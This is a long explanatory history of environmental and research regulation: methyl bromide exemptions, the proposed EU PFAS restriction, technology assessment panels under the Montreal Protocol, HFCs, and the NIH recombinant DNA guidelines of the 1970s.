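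| Year | Requested (% of 1991 baseline) | Allowed (% of 1991 baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 35, later about 37 |
| 2006 | 37 | About 32 |
| 2009 | 19.5 | About 17 |
| 2010 | 15.7 | About 13 |

The gap between the columns comes largely from cuts by the treaty's methyl bromide committee, which works under TEAP. The committee used standard assumptions, such as how much gas a field needs under a film that traps it, and reduced requests that exceeded them. American officials complained that these assumptions ignored local soils, slopes, pests and regulations. Other governments thought the committee had been too generous to the United States. They could point out that growers in Italy and Spain also started with large exemptions, yet the European Community stopped using methyl bromide on crops after 2008, when the United States was still getting about a sixth of its baseline.

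In its 2004 report, the panel reviewed ten chemical options and combinations for treating soil, along with heat, resistant varieties, grafting plants onto other roots and growing them without soil. Because few of these alternatives did everything methyl bromide did, much of the argument was about particular fields.

### The stockpile

American companies held roughly 13,000 tonnes of methyl bromide at the start of 2005, more than the whole exemption for that year. Under the 1997 test, new production was permitted only if stocks could not meet the need. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for allowing new production anyway. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the members' decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. Although the ban was law, enforcement of the conditions on its exemptions therefore depended on the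 government's willingness to apply them.

Other members kept pressing for existing stocks to be taken into account. In UNEP's *Decision XVII/9*, countries with exemptions for 2006 and 2007 renewed their commitment to do this, and each had to report how it had done so. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009) divided that year's supply between new material and inventory from before the phase-out.

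By 2016 the American exemption had fallen below 1 per cent of the baseline, nearly all of it for Californian strawberries and a little for cured pork. The United States requested no exemption for 2017. Other countries continued to request them, and UNEP's *Decision XXX/9* granted exemptions for 2019 and 2020.

### Gareau's criticism and the growers' reply

Gareau, who attributes the faster CFC phase-out to large producers' interests, regards the critical-use exemption as protectionism. He argues that the phrase about market disruption changed the basis for exemptions from what society needs to what an industry can afford. It allowed the American government to shield Californian strawberry growers from foreign competitors, and disputes over technical detail became a way to weaken the committee's advice.

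The growers replied that the alternatives performed worse in their fields than the committee had reported. One of the best replacements combined chloropicrin with 1,3-dichloropropene, a suspected carcinogen whose use California capped within each small district. A farmer whose neighbours had reached the cap could not legally switch to the mixture. Mexican competitors, as growers in a developing country, could use methyl bromide until 2015. The American government added that requesting exemptions complied with the treaty, which provided for them. Its requests were falling, and it was funding a large research programme.

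Methyl iodide gives the growers' case some support. Growers had been told for years that a substitute was coming, and they were right to doubt that this one would last. Methyl iodide was nearly a drop-in replacement and does little harm to ozone, and the EPA approved it in 2007. But scientists warned that it was dangerous to farm workers and people living nearby. California approved it over their objections in 2010, and the manufacturer withdrew it from the American market in 2012.

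The complaint about stocks still stands, however, because a shortage of alternatives might justify using methyl bromide in California but not making more of it while warehouses hold over a year's supply. Gareau seems right about the first few years, when requests exceeded the pre-ban production limit. His account fits the later years less well, because the exemption shrank steadily even though its loose wording stayed the same.

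### PFAS, the current European case

The European Union is now deciding on exemptions for a much larger group of chemicals. Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) repel water, grease and dirt, and are used in jackets, food packaging, pans, medical devices and machinery. They can take hundreds of years to break down, and they build up in people and the environment. In 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed banning nearly all uses of about 10,000 PFAS. The proposal covers the whole group partly to stop companies from replacing one PFAS with a similar one, according to Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026). HFC-134a, the gas that replaced CFCs in most inhalers, is a PFAS under the proposal's definition.

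Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency have assessed the plan. The risk committee estimated that a comprehensive restriction could cut emissions by about 96 per cent over 30 years. The socio-economic committee, which finished its work on 19 November 2026, backed a ban with exemptions for uses where a ban's cost to society would outweigh its benefit. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) reports that the committee found 18 months generally suitable as the standard transition period. The committee's test for exemptions differs from both of the ozone treaty's tests because it counts economic losses, as the methyl bromide test did, but weighs them against the harm.

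Most exemptions from the proposed EU PFAS restriction would last 13.5 years from the regulation's publication, according to the National Law Review's *Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (2026). It gives 2029 or 2030 as the expected publication date, which would keep those uses legal into the 2040s. Others expect the law sooner. As of early December 2026, the restriction is not binding, because the European Commission still has to draft the legal text and member states then have to vote on it.

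Both committees want extra measures to limit emissions from exempt uses, and the risk committee proposed site management plans, monitoring and labels. But the socio-economic committee lacked the information to judge what these measures would cost or achieve, according to ABC Color's *La agencia química de la UE respalda restringir PFAS a escala europea* (2026). Enforcement may be even harder. The EU's auditors found that a third of member states make no checks, according to onvista's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026).

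The lobbying resembles the methyl bromide dispute. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports a warning from Europe's drug industry federation that companies will move production abroad unless medicines get clear and lasting exemptions. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, wants exemptions to be time-limited and granted only for essential uses that have no alternative. Its proposal is close to the 1992 test.

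### When an exemption keeps the pressure on

An exemption's length is a poor guide to whether it works. The exemption for CFC inhalers lasted 20 years and the one for American methyl bromide lasted 12, yet the inhaler exemption worked better. It allowed only a small remnant of CFC production from the start, whereas the first methyl bromide exemption left American growers with about as much new supply as they had before the ban.

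The applicants' interests also differed. Several of the drug companies that asked for CFCs were also developing CFC-free inhalers, and each approved inhaler gave its maker a product to sell and a reason to want the exemption for that drug to end. A strawberry grower who gave up methyl bromide was left with only higher costs or a smaller crop.

The wording of an exemption can reward delay. Whether patients need a CFC inhaler depends on whether they can get another one, so each new product weakens the case for an exemption. The test for methyl bromide was market disruption, which is greatest when nobody has switched. An industry that puts off changing can therefore strengthen its own claim, unless outside experts can overrule it on the alternatives. The methyl bromide committee could at least recommend less than governments asked for, and the requirement to research alternatives also discouraged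 delay.

Fixed terms have a different weakness. If a good substitute appears four years into a 13.5-year exemption, users can ignore it for another nine years unless the law provides for a review. But companies know exactly when they will need a substitute, which is the certainty Benedick valued. Annual renewal lets regulators respond sooner when a substitute appears, but it involves constant paperwork and lobbying. In 2010 the United States set a separate end date for each inhaler medicine. This combined some of the advantages of both approaches, because regulators chose the dates after looking at what patients could already buy.

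The weakest part of the PFAS plan is probably its treatment of eight sectors that the socio-economic committee did not assess in detail, including printing, military equipment, machinery and technical textiles. The committee recommended temporarily exempting every use in those sectors until officials can decide whether a ban would be proportionate. If the law sets no final date, companies that are slow to provide the information officials need will keep their exemptions longest.

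## How technology assessment panels judge alternatives

The European committee that did not assess eight sectors in detail faced a common problem. Most people who know whether a printing press would run without PFAS work for companies that make or use presses, and those companies gain time by saying little. A government can question the companies at hearings, as the EPA did over car exhaust, and try to work out who is exaggerating. It can also give the job to a standing panel of experts. Such work is called technology assessment, which is expert study, organised for policymakers, of what a technology can do, what it may cause and what could replace it.

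Timing makes the work harder because a technology is easy to change only while its effects are still unknown. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, adds that sometimes the effects are known early, but only to the people developing the technology. CFCs illustrate the dilemma. In 1930 a handful of refrigerator makers could have chosen another fluid, but nobody had given them a reason to. By the time Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, whole industries depended on them.

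Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and recommended decisions that people can reverse or correct later. *Social Control of Technological Risks* mentions the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who described the same tension but emphasised uncertainty, whereas Collingridge emphasised the order of events. Their account seems closer to the ozone case, since governments in 1987 were still unsure of the harm although the technology had long been widespread.

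A panel can look for harms while a technology is still easy to change, which was much of what people hoped the US Office of Technology Assessment would do. Or it can look for ways to stop using a technology that people already depend on, as the ozone treaty's panel does.

### Advice to Congress, 1972 to 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because its members had few technical experts of their own and relied on the president's agencies for advice about the agencies' own projects. Committee chairs could request studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided which to accept. For each study, the staff recruited a panel of experts and interested parties to comment on drafts, but the staff wrote the report and took responsibility for it. The report set out several options and their likely consequences without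 recommending one.

The office produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. Some gave blunt judgements about whether a technology would work. In a 1984 paper for the office, the physicist Ashton Carter wrote that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. His conclusion angered supporters of President Reagan's plan to build one.

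In 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising to cut spending, including Congress's own. The Office of Technology Assessment cost a little over $20 million a year, and critics said that its studies took too long and that other bodies could do the work. Some Republicans fought to keep it, but Congress ended its funding and it closed in September 1995. It was probably easier to close because no law required Congress to use its reports and few members needed them to pass a bill.

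### The ozone treaty's panels

The Montreal Protocol requires its members to seek expert advice. Under Article 6, reprinted in UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, they must assess the treaty's limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels must report within a year of being convened.

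The treaty also makes it fairly easy to act on the panels' findings. Members can tighten the limit on a chemical already on the list by adopting an "adjustment". If they fail to reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that meets certain further conditions, and it binds every member, including those that voted against it. To control a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

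Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, set up the first panels in October 1988 without waiting for members' permission. The following May, he asked them to endorse the decision, and he later said he had wanted to give them something concrete to discuss. This account comes from *Report of the Task Force on Continuing TEAP Legacy* (Andersen, Pizano and Taddonio, 2007), a detailed but not very critical history by three members of the technology panel.

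There are now three panels. The scientific panel studies the state of the ozone layer, and the environmental effects panel studies what extra ultraviolet radiation does to people, plants and materials. TEAP, which members formed in 1990 by merging two of the original four panels, studies what could replace the controlled chemicals and what the change would cost. The separation is useful because an engineer from a refrigerator company can help work out how soon the company could stop using CFCs without first having to agree on the science of ozone loss over Antarctica.

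TEAP has 18 to 22 members, including the heads of its committees. It currently has five committees of about 20 experts, each covering one group of uses: foams; fire suppression; methyl bromide; medical uses and chemicals; and refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. Governments nominate and appoint the panel's members for up to four years at a time, aiming for about half to come from developing countries.

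UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, which governments adopted in 2012, sets the rules for TEAP and its committees. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from any government, company or campaign group. Observers may not attend meetings, and outsiders do not see drafts, but anyone may send in information or ask to present it. Members must try to reach consensus, and they must record minority views in their reports. Governments cannot edit the reports. TEAP may correct only facts and wording in a committee's report, though it can attach comments.

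TEAP may present information relevant to policy but may not recommend policy or judge national plans. It can tell governments that an industry could stop using a chemical by 1997, but not that the law should require it. Information and recommendations are hard to tell apart. In 1991 the chairs of the three panels wrote that "more stringent controls are justified now than in 1989", which most readers would take as a recommendation. The panel also recommends quantities when governments ask it to, as they do with exemptions.

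| | Office of Technology Assessment | TEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What might this technology do, and what are Congress's options? | How soon could each use of a listed chemical end, by what means and at what cost? |
| Members | Permanent staff, with a new advisory panel for each study | Outside experts, many from industry, who write the reports themselves |
| Link to a binding decision | None | Governments must review the limits at least every four years and can tighten them by vote |

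### From feasible cuts to legal ones

The first technology report drew on 110 experts from 22 countries, who assessed CFC uses one at a time. Foam-makers could cut their CFC use by 60 to 70 per cent by 1993 and almost end it by 1995 if the new HCFCs became available. Every use of the solvent CFC-113 could end by 2000. Most of the CFCs still used after that would go into old cooling equipment, especially in cars, and the experts expected this use to end within another five to ten years. Adding up the uses, they estimated an overall cut of 95 to 98 per cent by 2000.

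The panels' chairs then combined this with the atmospheric science. UNEP's 1989 synthesis gave governments five options and estimated how much chlorine each would leave in the atmosphere in 2050, compared with about 3 parts per billion at the time:

| Option | Chlorine in 2050 (parts per billion) |
|---|---|
| Keep the 1987 limits | About 8 |
| Phase out CFCs | About 6 |
| Also freeze methyl chloroform | About 4.5 |
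| Phase out CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride | About 3.5 |
| Do the same, and rely less on HCFCs | Slightly below 3 |

The 1987 treaty did not cover methyl chloroform or carbon tetrachloride. Methyl chloroform was a cheap solvent, and users could replace it with many of the same methods that replaced CFC-113. The synthesis showed that chlorine would still double under a complete ban on CFCs, and that substitutes existed for almost every use of the chemicals responsible for much of the remaining chlorine. Governments added both chemicals to the treaty in London in 1990.

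In 1991 the technology panel had 240 experts from 38 countries, and world CFC consumption was already 40 per cent below its 1986 level. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) reported that the expected costs had fallen since 1989, and that industrial countries could end virtually all use of the controlled chemicals between 1995 and 1997. Meeting those dates depended on several conditions, including that the new HCFCs and HFCs passed their toxicity tests and that companies recycled more.

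The decisions at London and Copenhagen follow these findings quite closely, though not exactly. The dates are for industrial countries.

| Chemical | Panel, 1989 | London, 1990 | Panel, 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 95–98% cut feasible by 2000 | Zero from 2000 | Virtual phase-out feasible by 1995–97 | Zero from 1996 |
| Halons | 50–60% cut feasible by 1997 | Zero from 2000 | Phase-out feasible by 1997 if users rely on existing stocks | Zero from 1994 |
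| Methyl chloroform | Virtual phase-out feasible by 2000 | Zero from 2005 | Virtual phase-out feasible by 1996 | Zero from 1996 |

The halon row differs from the others. In 1991 the halon committee did not explicitly consider a phase-out before 1997, yet governments chose 1994. They could do so partly because the committee had also estimated that, if production stopped, existing stocks of the main halon for fixed systems might be enough to maintain those in service for up to 45 years. Governments could also grant exemptions if the estimate proved wrong.

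The 1991 synthesis estimated that moving the CFC phase-out from 2000 to 1997 would cost several billion dollars, mainly because owners would have to replace or convert cooling equipment early, and that a still earlier date would cost disproportionately more. The panel had advised on what was possible, but governments decided whether it was worth the cost, and they chose 1996.

The technology panel's influence is harder to judge. In 1991 the scientific panel reported the first evidence of significant ozone loss outside the tropics in spring and summer, when more people are outdoors, and this would have pushed governments towards stricter limits anyway. Tolba doubted that they would have reached either the London or the Copenhagen agreement without both kinds of assessment. He had founded the panels, which may have biased him, but his claim is plausible. Even when alarming science gives governments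 a reason to act, they still need to know whether hospitals and food warehouses can cope with a ban in five years' time.

### Why the engineers helped

Earlier attempts to learn from industry how far CFC use could be cut had produced estimates that were too low. Two American studies in 1979, by the Rand Corporation and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, surveyed companies and interviewed their experts. Rand concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent at any price, and the Academy's committee put the limit at 50 per cent. Ten years later TEAP's predecessor estimated that cuts of 95 to 98 per cent were possible.

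The figures are not fully comparable. The American studies came after the ban on sprays, so they dealt with the harder uses, and engineers learned a lot during the 1980s. But these reasons do not seem enough to explain the difference. UNEP's 1989 synthesis stated that industry could cut CFCs by much more than half without any new chemicals, using methods such as recycling and cleaning with water.

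In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2002), Parson argues that a company's best engineers are expensive to lend out, and that no company wants to lend them to people drafting restrictions on it. Studies therefore usually get vague answers from industry or a firm defence of existing products. Regulators who suspect the answers are wrong lack the knowledge to prove it.

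After the 1987 treaty, firms that used CFCs faced a 50 per cent cut, with stricter cuts likely, and needed to learn how to run their factories with less CFC. TEAP's committees brought together more people who understood the problem than even the largest company employed. They also gave these people protection from antitrust law, which normally discourages competitors from planning together. A company that sent an engineer got help with its own deadline and learned which substitutes were gaining ground, and the engineer got to work with the best people from rival firms.

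Parson argues that the committees discouraged engineers from lying by mixing people who had similar expertise but opposing interests. Makers of substitutes wanted a fast phase-out, while the companies that would have to buy the substitutes wanted to avoid paying for a rushed one. If a supplier exaggerated how well a new solvent cleaned, someone else on the committee had probably tried it. Parson judges that the panel's estimates of feasible cuts were usually accurate or slightly too cautious.

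The clearest example is circuit boards, which manufacturers washed with CFC-113 to remove the residue left by soldering. In August 1987, a month before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, an AT&T engineer wrote in *Workshop on Cleaning Alternatives to CFC-113 in the Electronics Industry* (1987) that it would be easy to discuss cleaning technology in general while keeping AT&T's own processes secret. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, presented its work on replacing CFC-113 in a collection of papers for UNEP. Companies then formed the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection. Thome, Allen and colleagues, who sat on its technical committee, list AT&T, IBM, Motorola, Hitachi and Toshiba among its members. Stephen Andersen, who chaired TEAP's solvents committee, also sat on that technical committee.

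In 1989 the experts thought all use of CFC-113 as a solvent could end by 2000. By 1991 the solvents committee thought industrial countries already restricting the controlled solvents could give them up between 1992 and 1994. According to *Case Studies of Successful CFC Elimination*, AT&T planned to stop using CFCs by the end of 1994 and did so in 1993, using water sprays and terpenes, solvents made from plants. The company also sent staff to Hungary, Japan, Singapore and the former Soviet Union to demonstrate the methods.

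Parson notes that this kind of assessment, unlike a study of the ozone layer, can change what it measures. Engineers who meet to estimate how soon their industry can give up a solvent may solve some of the problems while doing so. Several panel members could also act on what they learned. Andersen chaired a US Defense Department committee that could approve substitutes. Gary Taylor, who headed the halon committee, also chaired fire-protection bodies that could stop the release of halon in tests and training.

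Rival companies could share information about cleaning unusually easily, because customers did not choose computers by how the circuit boards had been cleaned. Parson reports that participants held information back where the panel's judgement could decide whether particular firms succeeded or failed, and that where participants believed they could block further limits altogether, serious experts stayed away and the reports were weak. The method therefore needs companies to care about the panel's conclusions, but not so much that they treat its work as a contest.

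This kind of assessment also seems to need a limit, or at least a believable threat of one. Parson compares TEAP with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports on cutting emissions came mostly from academics and government researchers, covered very broad topics and had little effect on industry. He blames the IPCC's procedures, under which governments negotiate the summaries line by line, and wanted small industry groups to work on problems such as steelmaking or household appliances. But most countries then charged nothing for emitting greenhouse gases, so better procedures alone might not have persuaded a steel company to send its best engineers. Parson himself calls existing and expected regulation the strongest motive for taking part.

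This is a problem for anyone who wants experts to confirm that substitutes exist before the law sets a limit. Without a limit, the experts who know most have little reason to help, and governments are likely to get answers like those of 1979. Even under a limit, experts do not always find a way to comply. California already had its quota for electric cars in 1995, when the board's panel concluded, correctly, that the batteries were not ready.

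### Experts with something to sell

Between 1989 and 2007, industry supplied 47 per cent of TEAP's experts and governments supplied 23 per cent, by Andersen, Pizano and Taddonio's count. Employers or sponsors, rather than the treaty, pay for the experts' time, though a trust fund covers travel for those from developing and former communist countries. The three authors value this donated work and travel at about $2.6 million a year. TEAP's dependence on companies for both knowledge and labour is an obvious weakness.

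The committees' first organisers worried most about the CFC producers, which had spent years fighting regulation, and excluded their employees in 1989. They admitted those employees after 1990, once the companies supported a phase-out. Governments never again excluded the makers of a chemical, even when the makers of methyl bromide opposed the treaty. Jonathan Banks, who had helped to lead the methyl bromide committee, said that business interests "intent on dominating the debate" had targeted the committee, and that governments backed a reorganisation to restore its objectivity.

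Government employees can have conflicts of interest too. Andersen, Pizano and Taddonio write that the panel had more trouble enforcing its code of conduct on these employees and their paid consultants than on people from industry. Victor Buxton of Canada co-chaired the technology panel in 1989 and, according to UNEP's *Final Report*, also chaired the meeting of governments that received the panel's findings. Nobody seems to have objected, and his dual role may have helped the findings get a hearing, but it left little separation between advice and decision.

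The older rules, which UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP)* sets out, required members to disclose their business interests every year. They did not explain what should happen next, short of dismissal. The 2012 decision filled in much of this:

- A conflict of interest is any current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. The interests of a partner or dependant count.
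- Members must report any important change within 30 days. They may keep commercial secrets, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.
- If talks fail to settle a dispute, three-quarters of TEAP can vote to exclude a member from a particular piece of work. The exclusion may be complete, or may let the member join the discussion but not the decision.
- Nobody may serve while representing a government under the treaty, which would have ruled out Buxton's double role.

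The conflict-of-interest rules are still mild. A strong opinion, a past job or the hope of a future job does not count as a conflict. A committee can include someone whose employer sells one of the alternatives under review, as long as the person discloses it and colleagues see no serious problem. Excluding a member of TEAP itself takes a large majority of those colleagues, although the panel has to reach consensus on everything else.

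A stricter rule would remove many of the people who know whether a substitute works. TEAP instead relies on members with opposing interests to check one another, but its meetings are closed, so outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. Readers of a report can see who wrote it and whether anyone dissented, but not which objections a supplier persuaded other members to drop. Closed meetings probably also make engineers more willing to admit faults in their company's process. The best outside evidence is whether the estimates held up, and the estimates for CFCs did. There was much less agreement about the methyl bromide reports, where growers and governments fought over individual fields.

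Panel members with opposing interests also fail to correct an error they all share. Makers and users of a new refrigerant may disagree about its price, but neither has any reason to ask about a harm that falls on somebody else.

### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs contain no chlorine, so they do not deplete ozone, but they do trap heat. The experts knew this in 1989, and the synthesis report listed the warming effect of each candidate by weight, relative to a value of 1 for CFC-11. CFC-12 scored 2.8 to 3.4, and HFC-134a, its main replacement in cars and refrigerators, scored 0.24 to 0.29. On this comparison, replacing a kilogram of CFC-12 with a kilogram of HFC-134a would eliminate the ozone depletion and cut the warming effect to about a twelfth.

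The 1991 synthesis left out warming figures. Scientists had found that ozone loss cools the lower atmosphere, so they were no longer sure how much warming CFCs caused overall. The panels' chairs advised governments to watch energy use, because the electricity a refrigerator uses affects the climate more than the gas that leaks from it.

Comparing the chemicals kilogram for kilogram did not account for how much of them people would eventually use. Over a century, HFC-134a still warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and the number of air conditioners worldwide was about to grow enormously. The treaty also gave its members no reason to limit a chemical that did not deplete ozone.

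Unlike HFCs, HCFCs deplete ozone, though only slightly. The panels treated them as temporary from the start, and the 1991 synthesis described a move away from CFCs and then a second move away from their replacements. At Copenhagen in 1992, governments agreed to limit HCFCs and eventually phase them out, so a company that bought HCFC equipment knew it would have to switch again. Buyers of HFC equipment had no such warning from the ozone treaty until October 2016, when members adopted the Kigali Amendment. It requires industrial countries to cut HFCs, measured by their warming effect, by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries to cut them by 80 or 85 per cent by the mid to late 2040s.

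Hydrocarbons, another substitute, were available for some uses much sooner. *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology and Economic Assessment Panels* (Albritton and Kuijpers, 1999) dates the first HFC-134a refrigerators to 1990–1992 and hydrocarbon refrigerators to the next few years. Hydrocarbons barely warm the climate, but they are flammable, so manufacturers have to limit the amount in each machine. If governments had announced in 1992 that HFCs were temporary too, more manufacturers might have gone straight to hydrocarbons and avoided a second conversion.

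Given what was known then, governments were still right to replace CFCs before anyone had found a harmless substitute. UNEP estimated in 1989 that each further year of CFC emissions at the then-current rate would add about five years to the time the atmosphere needed to return to the chlorine levels of the early 1970s. CFCs were also much stronger greenhouse gases than the HFCs that replaced them. The regular reviews gave governments a way to correct their decision, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. But the correction took about a quarter of a century, and for most of that time companies were building factories for HFCs.

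The panel's work has since widened, and governments now ask for experts who understand energy efficiency, safety standards and climate benefits as well as chemistry. UNEP's *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP)* lists reports from 2023, 2024 and 2025 on HFC-23. This very strong greenhouse gas is a by-product that factories release when they make HCFC-22, one of the first substitutes for CFC-12.

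## A limit on research itself: recombinant DNA from 1974 to 1979

Governments limited CFCs, car engines and methyl bromide only after decades of use. In the mid-1970s, American biologists and the agency that funded most of them restricted a kind of experiment that was about two years old and had harmed nobody. They did not yet have a safer way to do the same experiments, but one of the biologists offered to develop one.

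Recombinant DNA is a technique for moving genes between species. A biologist takes a small loop of DNA called a plasmid out of a bacterium, cuts it open with an enzyme and joins in a piece of another organism's DNA. The loop then goes back into a bacterium, which copies it every time the cell divides. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, puts the added DNA at less than a thousandth of the cell's own, but in 1974 nobody could say for certain what it might do.

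### The 1974 halt and the Asilomar meeting

The alarm began at Stanford University, where the biochemist Paul Berg and a graduate student, Janet Mertz, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). If the bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might spread cancer. Berg could not rule this out, and dropped the experiment. Yi (2025) argues that the experiments Mertz and another student planned and then abandoned caused excitement as well as fear. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a simpler method of splicing genes that many more laboratories could use.

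In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to stop recombinant DNA molecules from spreading. The halt covered experiments with genes from tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to antibiotics. They asked only for care with other animal DNA. The halt was not binding, since nobody had the power to enforce it, but researchers around the world observed it.

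About 150 people from 15 countries met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), a summary of the meeting, recommended that most of the work go ahead under precautions that would start strict and loosen as people learned more. A few experiments were to stay off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs. Scientists who wanted to copy DNA from birds or mammals were to use bacteria that had been shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory, because such DNA was more likely than fish DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Nobody yet had bacteria that met this requirement, so in practice the limit came before a safe substitute existed.

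### Physical and biological containment

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned some experiments and set two requirements for most of the rest.

The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory. P1 was the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 restricted access, banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth and required safety cabinets for some procedures. P3 required air to flow into the laboratory. P4 required scientists to work through glove ports in airtight cabinets, behind airlocks and showers.

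Biological containment means using an organism that is unlikely to survive if it escapes. The starting point was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* taken from a Stanford hospital patient in the 1920s and kept in laboratories ever since. K-12 with a plasmid that could not move to other bacteria on its own counted as EK1. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the bacterium or the plasmid further, until the inserted DNA survived outside special laboratory conditions in no more than one in 100 million cells. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

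The EK2 test counted surviving DNA because a dying bacterium may pass its plasmid to a healthy neighbour. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a draft with comments from a public hearing in February 1976, suggests testing the safety features separately as well as together. If one cell in 10,000 gets past one defect, and one in 10,000 gets past another, about one in 100 million should get past both. This estimate holds only if the defects are independent, so the draft also calls for tests that mix several strains and give the DNA every chance to spread.

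The guidelines then matched the two kinds of containment to the source of the DNA. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out the combinations. These are the rules for inserting an unsorted mixture of DNA fragments from adult tissue into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Minimum containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
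| Most plants and simple organisms such as yeast | P2 and EK1 |
| Fish, frogs and reptiles | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds and most mammals | P3 and EK2 |
| Humans and other primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Anyone who wanted to work with a mixture of mouse or chicken genes therefore had to wait until NIH certified an EK2 system, however good their laboratory was. Some work could start sooner. A scientist who had purified a single harmless bird gene could use an ordinary K-12 strain in a P3 laboratory, and DNA from frog embryos needed only P2 and EK1. But few research centres had a P3 or P4 laboratory, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. Work with human genes in a P3 laboratory required an EK3 system, and by January 1977 nobody had submitted one for certification.

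At the February hearing, someone asked whether NIH should allow EK1 for only two more years, to force development of EK2 and EK3. That would have been a technology-forcing rule like the 1970 limits on car exhaust. The final guidelines set no such deadline, but they reserved some of the most interesting experiments for people with a safer bacterium, which gave biologists a reason to make one.

Biologists also argued over what kind of substitute to look for. Robert Sinsheimer wanted to abandon *E. coli* for a microbe not associated with people or animals. Berg replied that biologists knew *E. coli* better than any alternative, so it offered the best chance of a safe system. The guidelines encouraged work on other microbes, but biologists, like the carmakers who chose HFC-134a, preferred something close to what they already had, and the first certified systems all used a modified K-12 or one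 of its viruses.

### Curtiss's self-destructing strain

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had been among the most worried and had wanted to extend the 1974 halt to virtually all gene-splicing. At Asilomar he proposed a strain of *E. coli* that would destroy itself outside the laboratory, and volunteered to make it, as Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported.

His strain, chi-1776, could not make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall, or thymine, a component of DNA, so the laboratory had to supply both. A chi-1776 cell that escaped would grow without the material for its wall and burst. Without thymine, it also could not copy its DNA, including any foreign gene it carried. A later review, *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*, calls it the first *E. coli* strain built to depend on supplied nutrients as a safety measure.

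Curtiss made his offer in February 1975, and by January 1977 Singer could report that NIH had certified chi-1776 for use with either of two plasmids. NIH had also certified a weakened virus from another group, so the field did not depend on Curtiss alone. Each certification covered a particular combination, so a laboratory with the right bacterium might still have to wait for the plasmid it wanted. The plasmid pBR322 was certified only in July 1977, according to a memo in Hughes's oral history of Boyer's laboratory.

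Curtiss sat on the NIH committee that advised on certification, and a patent covers the strain. Like the ozone panels, then, NIH relied on experts with an interest in the substitute. The final decision belonged to Donald Fredrickson, then NIH's director.

Chi-1776 did well in tests as a safety device. *Bactericidal activity of human serum against Escherichia coli chi1776* (Alexander, Alexander and Curtiss, 1980) found that blood serum from both healthy and ill people killed it readily. This mattered because some of the laboratories using it were near hospitals. Other researchers tried repeatedly to establish it in germ-free rats and mice, which should have been easy to colonise, and could not recover a living cell.

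Chi-1776 was also good enough for serious research, though fairly hard to grow. In 1978 Lydia Villa-Komaroff and colleagues used it with pBR322 to make rat proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. The drug company Abbott planned to use it too, according to a press report filed with Fornell (1977), *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*. The culture collection DSMZ still lists it as a "safety host" in *DSM 3804*. Nobody can show that it prevented an accident, because the strain it replaced also turned out to be harmless.

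### Who had to obey

Fredrickson, who wrote the guidelines, is careful to say in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they were not a law, and he notes that they mostly used the word "should". But institutions that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow them, and NIH could withdraw a grant from anyone who did not, so for those researchers the guidelines were close to a binding limit. Other government funders, such as the National Science Foundation, soon applied the same rules to their own grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH support after he tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA in 1980 without permission.

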